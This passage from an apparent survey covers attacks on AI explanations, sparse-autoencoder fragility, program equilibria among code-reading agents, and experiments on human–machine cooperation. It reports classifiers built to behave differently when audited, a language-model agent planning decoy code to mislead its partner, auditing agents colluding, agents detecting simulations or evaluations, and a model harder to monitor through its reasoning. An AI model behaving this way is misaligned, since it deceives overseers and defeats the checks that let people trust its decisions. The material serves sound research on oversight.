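Dombrowski and colleagues reduced the curvature that causes the problem by replacing each ReLU with a softplus, $\ln(1+e^{\beta z})/\beta$, which rounds off the kink. A smaller $\beta$ gives a smoother function and a tighter bound on how far the gradient can turn. They changed the network only when computing the explanation, so its predictions did not change. With $\beta$ around 1, this largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one.

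However, the map now describes a smoother function than the one that makes the decision. In the one-input example, averaging the slope over several ripples gives 1, which summarizes the overall trend well but is wrong about the effect of a tiny change at $x = 0$. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) derives this trade-off for saliency maps in general, showing that more robust maps describe the model less accurately.

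A developer can avoid the mismatch by making the model itself smoother. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), weight decay, softplus units and a penalty on the Hessian during training all made explanation maps more stable. The evidence for the Hessian penalty includes a test with random perturbations, which is easier to pass than a deliberate attack. Adversarial training can also stabilise maps, but either approach gives the developer a new model, whose maps can't explain the old model's decisions.

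*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains the model to widen the gaps between the importance scores of different inputs, instead of targeting curvature. If two pixels have scores of 0.50 and 0.49, shifting each by 0.005 makes them tie, whereas scores of 0.70 and 0.30 would each have to shift by 0.20. Wider gaps protect the ranking of the inputs, which may be all the manager needs.

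### When the model's owner is the attacker

The attacks so far alter the input, which a seller could do to the clinic. The agent's vendor can alter the model itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and expects a regulator to check it with LIME or a similar method, SHAP. Both estimate each input's importance by testing the classifier on many altered copies of a case. These copies often look unlike real data, so the company can train a detector to recognise them and build the classifier

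$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a test,}\end{cases}$$

where $f$ discriminates and $\psi$ doesn't.

Slack and colleagues tried this attack on three datasets used to predict reoffending, violent crime and credit risk. $f$ decided by race alone in the first two and by gender alone in the third. The table shows how often the attack replaced the sensitive feature as the most important one when $\psi$ used a single harmless feature. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$ on real cases.

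| Dataset | Success against LIME | Success against SHAP | Agreement with $f$ (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifier built to fool LIME agreed with $f$ on every real case, so it hid the discrimination without reducing it. The perfect score against SHAP is less impressive because that classifier disagreed with $f$ on a quarter of real cases, so it did not fully reproduce the discrimination it was meant to hide.

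The attack works only if the detector can tell tests from real cases. A regulator could therefore take real records, change only the person's race and compare the decisions. The changed records should still look real to the detector. The clinic's manager could do the same by swapping the suppliers' names on real offers.

An owner can also manipulate gradients in ways other than adding the same function to every class score. Suppose a model has two inputs and the second is zero in all real data. Then $f = x_1$ and $f = x_1 + 100x_2$ give identical outputs on that data, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$, so a saliency map of the second model highlights an input that never affects its output on real data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) uses a general version of this argument. Whoever trains a model can keep its behaviour on realistic inputs and freely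 choose its slopes in directions that lead away from them.

### Features in language models

For language models, the explanation is often a list of active sparse-autoencoder features and their labels. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much these lists change when an attacker replaces or adds one token. They used two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B, four collections of short texts, and 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each combination.

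Only about 20–30% of the most active features stayed the same after the attack. When the attack was designed to match the features of an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with them. It could also control over 60% of the individual features the researchers selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off.

The model's own activations seemed to change much less. Simple classifiers trained on them could still recognise each text's broad category, such as a harmful request, and the share they missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders are more fragile than the models. However, each classifier checked only one broad property, so the activations may have changed in other ways. Li and colleagues also assume that replacing one token changes the meaning only slightly, but in a ten-token text it can change the subject, and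 then the features should change too.

A test with synonyms largely avoids this objection. Replacing one word with a synonym left 66–73% of the most active features in place and never switched any of the selected individual features on or off. Ordinary rewording therefore changes much of the list of most active features, but the strongest ones seem to remain.

Rare features are less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They studied autoencoders that keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores. If $k = 2$ and the top three scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, a slight rewording can push the second feature out, even though its score has hardly changed.

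In GPT-2, rare features (active 0.5–5% of the time) stayed active in 65.0% of cases with a small dictionary and low $k$, but in only 58.5% with a dictionary four times as large and a higher $k$. The rate for common features fell less, from 99.8% to 95.6%. When Huang and colleagues varied the two factors separately, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features by an average of 14.8 percentage points, while dictionary size made little difference. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

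Raising $k$ also helped the autoencoder reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction error, which Gorton and Lewis used to compare robust and ordinary networks, is therefore a poor measure of whether individual features are stable. Training the autoencoder to keep active features ranked above their closest competitors after paraphrasing made rare features 8.83 points more stable, with little loss in reconstruction. Some rare features may represent particular words, in which case a paraphrase should switch them off. But a feature for something like a forged certificate would also be rare, and the purchasing agent's developer would want to rely on it.

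Some of this instability is systematic. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave 1,000 prompts to eight language models with 27 autoencoders, varying the surrounding context, formatting, punctuation and wording. In all 27, changes to context and formatting shifted features more than small edits did. The features that moved most consistently on some versions of a prompt moved the same way on new versions 95.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% for randomly selected features.

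Such shifts can affect a safety check. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the features of two models, then left the classifiers fixed. In Gemma, the consistently shifting features changed the classifier's score by 0.240 on average, while other features with similar weights changed it by 0.022. The shifts also helped predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong when someone rephrased or reformatted them, so a developer could send those prompts to a person for review.

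Even with no change to the text, the list of features depends on how the autoencoder was trained. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2025) that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that don't recur are again the rarer ones, active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that recur. A developer who finds a rare feature should therefore check that a second autoencoder learns it too.

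### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, although it may not be a faithful explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests that instructed it to evade monitoring, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. It also reports that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to prompt injection and to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In this case, reasoning became a less reliable explanation as robustness to attack improved, but a single release can't show whether one change caused the other.

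## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can read one another?

Before shipping forty chairs to a clinic, a seller's agent could read the source code of the clinic's purchasing agent to check whether the clinic will pay in full. When players can't read each other's code, the only equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is for both to defect, because neither player's choice affects the other's.

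The outcome can change if each side delegates its decision to a program that reads the other side's program before acting. If one side switches to a program that defects, the other side's program can then respond by defecting too, which removes the gain from defecting.

Game theorists call a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither side could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. Two programs that always defect are still a program equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff above 1 against a program that always defects. But when programs can read each other's code, there are also equilibria in which both cooperate.

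### Copies, proofs and simulations

The simplest cooperative program compares the partner's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz analysed it in 2004, and Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea back to the 1980s. If both sides submit this program, each gets 3 under the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0). A side that submits anything else makes its partner defect and gets at most 1, so neither side gains by switching.

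But "anything else" includes the same program with one extra space or a renamed variable. Both sides then defect, although their code does the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the problem with two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Each values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000 units from the combined $20,000, compared with 30,000 if both clean their own streets. They could get the better outcome by submitting identical programs, but each fund's software would probably contain code specific to its own causes.

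A sturdier program checks what its partner will do, however the partner's code is written. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot cooperates only with partners that will cooperate with it, so no partner can exploit it.

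It's less obvious what two copies of DupocBot do. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this:

1. Let $P$ be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy".
2. If a short enough proof of $P$ exists, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.
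3. The proof system can establish step 2 from DupocBot's source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.

A proof of $P$ therefore exists, and the two copies cooperate if they search far enough. Barász and colleagues introduced this kind of cooperation in 2014 for idealised agents with no limit on proof length. Critch later adapted Löb's theorem to searches that stop at a fixed length.

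The theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot produces CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. The same argument shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open question, for the proof system they use, by proving that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates.

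Some pairings remain unresolved. Suppose DupocBot's partner searches for a proof that it is facing CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The partner will cooperate with DupocBot only because its search fails, and nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove that failure within the same length limit. The searches are too long to run in practice, so Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about what the programs would do and checked the proofs by computer.

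Oesterheld's 2019 design, which Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe, replaces the proof with a simulation. Each program cooperates immediately with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs the partner's program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program in the chain cooperates without simulating, and the others then copy it. The chain ends with probability 1, after an average of $1/\varepsilon$ programs, or twenty if $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the programs always simulated each other, they would never finish.

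A program that always defects would meet cooperation only 5% of the time, so its expected payoff is

$$0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 1 = 1.2,$$

compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting at random half the time gives about 2.3, which is still worse than steady cooperation. Unlike the copy test, this program also cooperates with a reworded version of itself. In return, it loses out to a constant defector one time in twenty, which DupocBot never does.

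### Cooperating on the basis of similarity

All three designs give each program its partner's complete code, which is rare in practice. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents could cooperate if they saw only a single number for how different they are.

In the simplest example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

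Suppose one side lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so its agent cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, and defects 20% of the time. The partner still has a threshold of 1 but also observes the gap, so it defects 10% of the time. Defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's payoff by 3, so the side that lowered its threshold gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from its partner's. If each act of cooperation were worth only 1.5 to the partner, the loss would be 0.15 and lowering the threshold would increase that side's payoff.

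Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, such agents can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes full cooperation. But they choose the measure to fit the outcome, and it can be as simple as assigning 0 to one particular program and 1 to every other. That is the same as the copy test, except that someone other than the agents carries it out. Some measures even support lopsided outcomes, such as one player always cooperating while the other defects a third of the time.

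A second theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. The measure must treat the two players alike, an exact copy must look at least as similar as any other program, and a large difference must give no information about what the partner will do. The game must also be symmetric, and each player's action must add a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the other player does. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't satisfy the last condition, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector.

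The theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but agents also have to find them. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player $-1$ and mutual defection $-5$. The networks took turns adapting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, both usually ended up defecting, with an average payoff of $-5.26$. A network that always defects gives its partner no reason to cooperate with similar networks, so neither starts cooperating.

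The researchers then added a first stage of training that rewarded each network for doing well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This taught the networks to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. When they then adapted to each other, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 pairs was $-2.77$, a little closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection. So the networks didn't discover cooperation by themselves, and after the first stage had taught it to them, they kept only part of it.

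Fuller access to the partner's code doesn't solve this learning problem. Hutter (2020), whose experiments Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, let agents simulate each other the way Oesterheld's 2019 program does. Agents that only adapted to their partner's current behaviour again failed to cooperate. Agents did cooperate when their training method took into account how their own behaviour changes what the partner learns.

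### Language models as readers and writers of code

Language models might avoid the brittleness of the copy test and the effort of formal proofs, because they can judge what a program does without proving it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, using 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

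To check that the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies ("masked"), then replaced nearly every name in the code with meaningless text ("obfuscated"). In the table, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and the others were told to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
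|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models lost at most five percentage points of accuracy on obfuscated code, while a copy test would have failed on every renamed program. Newer models would probably do better, but even o4-mini misjudged about one program in eight, and always giving the more common answer would have been right at least half the time. The models were also less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's does. Nobody had written these programs to fool a reader, but a dishonest seller would have reason to.

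Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, two agents each wrote a new program after seeing their partner's previous one, and the programs could read each other's current code while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximize their own score, others to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, and others to mislead their partner where that helped. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but the partner loses two if the coin is the partner's colour.

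The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, according to the GPT-4o model that classified the programs. In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its partner's next move and respond to it, and to hide this behind a decoy function and comments describing a simple greedy rule. The finished program predicted the partner's move but contained neither the decoy nor the misleading comments, so a careful reader could have seen what it did.

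The deceptive agents didn't score much higher than their partners, and they took only moderate advantage of cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate populations in which more successful types of agent become more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their score took over from every starting mixture.

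It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from reading code, because the experiment had no version with hidden code and repeated play alone can sustain cooperation. The programs inspected their partner's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents increasingly wrote variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and needs only the history of play. However, the agents still read each other's programs between stages, and GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of later programs as showing no reaction to the partner's previous program.

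A smaller test has the same weakness. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write pairs of programs that cooperate when their code is similar, without letting the two program writers coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the instructions also suggested cooperating first and falling back on tit-for-tat, and programs that did this could produce much the same pattern without comparing any code.

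### Strategies written in plain language

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of a program. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, acts as a judge. It reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

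A player values $v$ units at $\ln(1+v)$, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by $\ln 61 - \ln 31 \approx 0.68$ and raises the recipient's by $\ln 31 \approx 3.43$, about five times as much. If the documents were hidden, the dictator would always do better by taking everything, because no one else could respond to that choice. When the documents are readable, other dictators can respond to a strategy of taking by withholding their share.

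Glass had nine strategies play each other and themselves in both roles. These are six of them:

| Strategy | Decision as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares with those that would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, but not with those that share with exploiters | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
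| Conditional cooperator | Shares with those that follow norms of reciprocal cooperation | 56.30 |
| Generous | Always shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78, so the result doesn't depend on a single model's judgment. But the ranking reflects the nine strategies Glass chose, seven of which cooperate conditionally.

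For two copies of Mirror, as for two copies of DupocBot, "share if the other would share with me" is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Löb's theorem settles which outcome occurs for DupocBot, but nothing in Mirror's document does. The judge chose sharing, and Glass attributes that choice to the judge, not to the strategy. A more suspicious judge could have read the same documents and had both copies take.

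Glass also varied how much a half share is worth compared with the whole. Cooperative strategies took over a simulated population whenever half was worth more than 50% of the whole, as it is for anyone averse to risk. Below that point, two players who share do worse than two who take, so they have no reason to cooperate.

### How much do agents need to see?

Glass's judge sees complete strategies, but real agents usually know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues therefore varied how much each program learns about its partner. In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its partner might be. It adds up the probabilities of the partners it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would cooperate if the total were 0.85 but not if it were 0.75. They defined transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, as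 the share of the initial uncertainty about the partner's identity that the information removes.

Eight programs, including DupocBot and a constant defector, played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and $-1$. At full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included DupocBot.

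Below full transparency, cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When the programs required a probability of 0.8 and had information about their partner's behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated at 0.48. When they required a probability of only 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation, or 0.07 if the information was about the partner's source code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

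The exact thresholds mean little outside this model because they depend on its eight programs and on an assumption about pairings whose outcome nobody can yet prove. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold above which it always did. Part of the abruptness probably comes from the programs' all-or-nothing rule. The model also included only honest information.

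Duclaux and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies beyond the eight programs. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the partner sees, a player could replace a cooperating program with a defecting one that looks the same, and the partner would go on cooperating. Since a player always does better by defecting, no cooperative pair can be an equilibrium. More generally, the possible outcomes (leaving aside randomly chosen programs) are the same as in the game without readable programs. A purchasing agent could therefore publish every line of its code except the one that decides whether to pay, and the seller would have no more reason to trust it than before.

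The paper's title calls this cooperation collusion because the paper is mainly about agents that are supposed to check each other. If the clinic has one agent buy chairs and another audit the purchases, the manager doesn't want the auditor to ignore overpayments in the knowledge that the buyer will return the favour. The two agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which "defecting" means reporting the other. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the same research questions arise when the goal is to prevent cooperation. Transparency that helps the buyer and seller trade honestly could also help two sellers keep prices high, so designers have to decide which agents may read each other.

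### From source code to neural networks

Most AI agents run on neural networks, and a partner could see every weight of a network without being able to tell what it will do. How much this matters depends on how an agent checks its partner. A copy test can compare two lists of weights without understanding them, but any extra training would make the lists differ. Simulation only requires running the partner's network, although a chain of twenty runs could take a lot of compute for a large model. A proof would require reasoning about the weights themselves, and even the circuits that Elimadi found for one simple behaviour in GPT-2 Small were too large for a person to follow easily.

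Training a network to read another is hard too. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that successful models are usually far larger than their inputs, but when two networks read each other, at least one has to take in a network with at least as many parameters as its own. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and language models, and expect tools for studying a network's internals to help close it. Those tools would have to work even on a partner that benefits from looking cooperative, and an attacker can already change most of the features that one such tool, a sparse autoencoder, shows as active.

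Supporters of readable agents suggest a simpler approach, in which the network writes a short program that plays the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people and other agents can inspect and test such code, and in some cases formally verify it, although they didn't try verification themselves. This works when the whole decision fits into a program, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma, but it's harder to see how a program would cover an open-ended negotiation about chairs. Glass replies that nobody learns another party's strategy from source code anyway; people investigate and write a summary, which a language model can read. But the judge in Glass's game applies the document itself, so the document can't misdescribe the strategy the way a real summary could.

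That leads to a second problem, which is that the program an agent shows may not be the one it runs. If a seller could swap programs after the buyer read the first one, the theorem about undetectable changes would apply and cooperation would collapse. Simulation has a similar weakness with neural networks. Oesterheld's program works because the partner receives the same inputs in the simulation as in the real game, but a network that detected the simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues make this point about black-box testing in general, and connect it to AI models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

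This problem didn't arise in the experiments on language models because the researchers ran the submitted programs or applied the submitted documents themselves. An online marketplace could do the same for the clinic and its suppliers. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could report how similar two agents are. Both solutions seem workable, but the agents would have to trust whoever runs the programs or measures the similarity instead of trusting each other.

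Being readable can also make an agent easier to exploit. In Glass's tournament, Cooperation coalition came within 0.05 points of first place partly by taking from four strategies that shared with it, including Generous. In the Coin Game, the deceptive agent could predict its partner's moves because the partner's code followed a fixed greedy rule.

The defenders reply that only some readable programs are vulnerable. DupocBot is completely readable, but no partner can get it to cooperate and then defect against it. However, this guarantee covers only the choice between cooperating and defecting, not bargaining over a price. If the purchasing agent's code accepts any chair under $200, a seller that reads it can ask for $199, and both sides will honour a deal that is bad for the clinic. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, in general, full transparency also permits equilibria that are much worse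 for some or all players than those of the original game. An agent could limit the damage by revealing only whether it will keep an agreement and hiding the prices it would accept, if the seller can verify the part it sees.

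## Do openness and explanations help people cooperate with machines?

A salesperson who bargains with the clinic's purchasing agent can't read its code as another agent might, but the clinic can be open with her in other ways. It can disclose that she is dealing with a machine, have the agent tell her what it will do next, or have it explain why it turned down her last offer. Researchers call all of these transparency, though a person can have any one without the others.

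People cooperate with machines that explain nothing, as the first experiment below shows, so interpretability is not a precondition of cooperation. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) takes the opposite view, saying that cooperation between people and algorithms requires trust and that only explainability can create it. It is harder to tell whether openness makes cooperation more likely.

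### Disclosing that the partner is a machine

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) varied both whether people played with a human or a bot and which of the two they were told they had. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Of the 350 who played with another person, they told 170 the truth and 180 that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, they told 188 the truth and 160 that their partner was human. The bots used S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

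Whatever the researchers had told them about their partner, people cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with other people (41%). But disclosing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. As a result, people cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real people, but less with bots that were openly labelled. By the end of the game, they cooperated as much with labelled bots as with people, but only because cooperation between people had declined.

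The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether or not the partner had cooperated so far. This suggests that people judged the same moves less favourably when they thought a machine had made them. The gap was still there after fifty rounds. It also remained when the researchers told another 190 people that they would probably do better by treating the bot as a human.

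The bots' own behaviour may have helped maintain the gap. S++ tracks its expected payoff, and as that falls, it becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Labelled bots met more defection, so their expected payoffs fell further than those of disguised bots. People's prejudice could therefore have made the bots less cooperative, and the experiment can't distinguish this effect from prejudice that persisted even when the bots treated people well.

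Results from other experiments are mixed on how much a label matters. According to *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, bots that help others gain less trust than people who do the same. But in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, marking which members of a network were bots had no significant effect on the group's wealth or satisfaction. When the bots reciprocated, average wealth was 248 with labels and 228 without. This comparison added only 128 people in 32 networks, so it could have missed a modest effect.

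In an experiment with 1,198 people, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found that people reciprocated much more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that nobody would. Without information about the earnings, people showed only weak concern for the machine's payoff. The purchasing agent might therefore lose less by disclosing that it is a machine if it also said it was buying for a clinic.

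Language models allow a further test because they can talk to their partners. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 students in China play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before every round. Some students played with each other, and the rest played with agents based on GPT-4 that had instructions to be cooperative, selfish or fair. A fair agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest, giving slightly more weight to its own.

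When the students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as other students did with each other (a non-significant difference of 0.11 standard deviations). They cooperated less with the cooperative agents (by 0.52 standard deviations) and less still with the selfish ones (by 0.97). The main results were the same when the researchers told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". So the agents' behaviour seems to have mattered more than the label, although those students still knew that they might be facing a machine.

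The most generous agents did worse than the fair ones. People had a new partner each round, so nobody could retaliate later, and a partner that always cooperated was safe to exploit. The students who met cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit them or reciprocate. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people faced the same strategy over many rounds. There, a partner that always cooperated raised the odds of cooperation about as much as one that played tit-for-tat (2.3 and 2.5 times the odds with a partner that chose at random).

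Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This doesn't justify building such agents, because the pattern is a correlation across three types of agent that differed in other ways. Students also broke their own promises more often with fair agents than with each other, and overall cooperation was level partly because fair agents secured more agreements.

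If disclosure reduces cooperation, one response is to let bots hide that they are machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that a bot can't ask its partner for permission to do this, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to accept such a policy in advance. They compare it to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The argument for hiding depends on how much cooperation disclosure loses, and it weakens if openly labelled agents can do as well as people.

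### Saying what the machine will do

Telling people what a machine plans to do may matter more than telling them what it is. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied repeated games in which 180 of their 234 participants knowingly played against GPT-5.2. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.8. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player nothing. By the calculation for repeated games, steady cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least

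$$\frac{37-30}{37-17} = 0.35.$$

The chance was far above that, but mutual defection was also an equilibrium. People reached one equilibrium or the other depending on what they expected from the AI.

Without a chat, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. The AI opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games in every version, so the chat changed how people behaved at the start rather than how the AI did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one chat was enough because the AI followed the rule it stated and rarely defected first, leaving little for later chats to repair.

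The chat also let people make their own promises, and they nearly always kept the cooperative ones. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of hearing the machine's plan. A stricter test would let the AI announce its strategy but not let the person reply.

When people chatted before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person. The difference was borderline significant and no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because chats with the AI could last 120 seconds and chats between people only 40, and the two groups came from different universities. People who could chat with the AI cooperated with it no less than with a person, but because no group of people played each other without chat, the experiment can't show that chat removed an earlier bias.

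People who work with a machine may need to know more than whether it will cooperate. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied teams whose members didn't know in advance how the others made decisions. They gave people simplified descriptions of the machine's policy that conveyed different amounts of information about the situation. The benefits depended strongly on who was in the team, so a description that helps one team may not help another.

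### Explaining a recommendation

The clinic's manager works with the purchasing agent rather than competing against it, and she has to decide when to accept its recommendations. The natural test is whether the two make better decisions together than either would alone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) ran this test on three tasks. People judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, getting 84% right on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT. Everyone with AI help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted passages for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT. About 100 people took part in each version.

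People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants found explanations prepared by a person useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own, but the explanations prepared by a person did not lead to better decisions.

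The averages hide two opposite effects. When the AI was right, explaining its answer made people more accurate. When it was wrong, explaining its answer made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT. This is over-reliance, in which an explanation makes people accept wrong advice more often as well as right advice. Suppose the AI is right with probability $p$, and an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by $r$ and of wrong advice by $w$. In a choice between two answers, accuracy then changes by

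$$p\,r - (1-p)\,w.$$

When the AI is right 84% of the time ($p = 0.84$), a rise of 2 percentage points for right advice and 10 for wrong advice leaves accuracy almost unchanged, because right advice is much more common. If the AI were right only 65% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by about 2.2 points. An explanation that looks harmless in a test can therefore lower accuracy later if the AI gets worse, for example because a market has changed.

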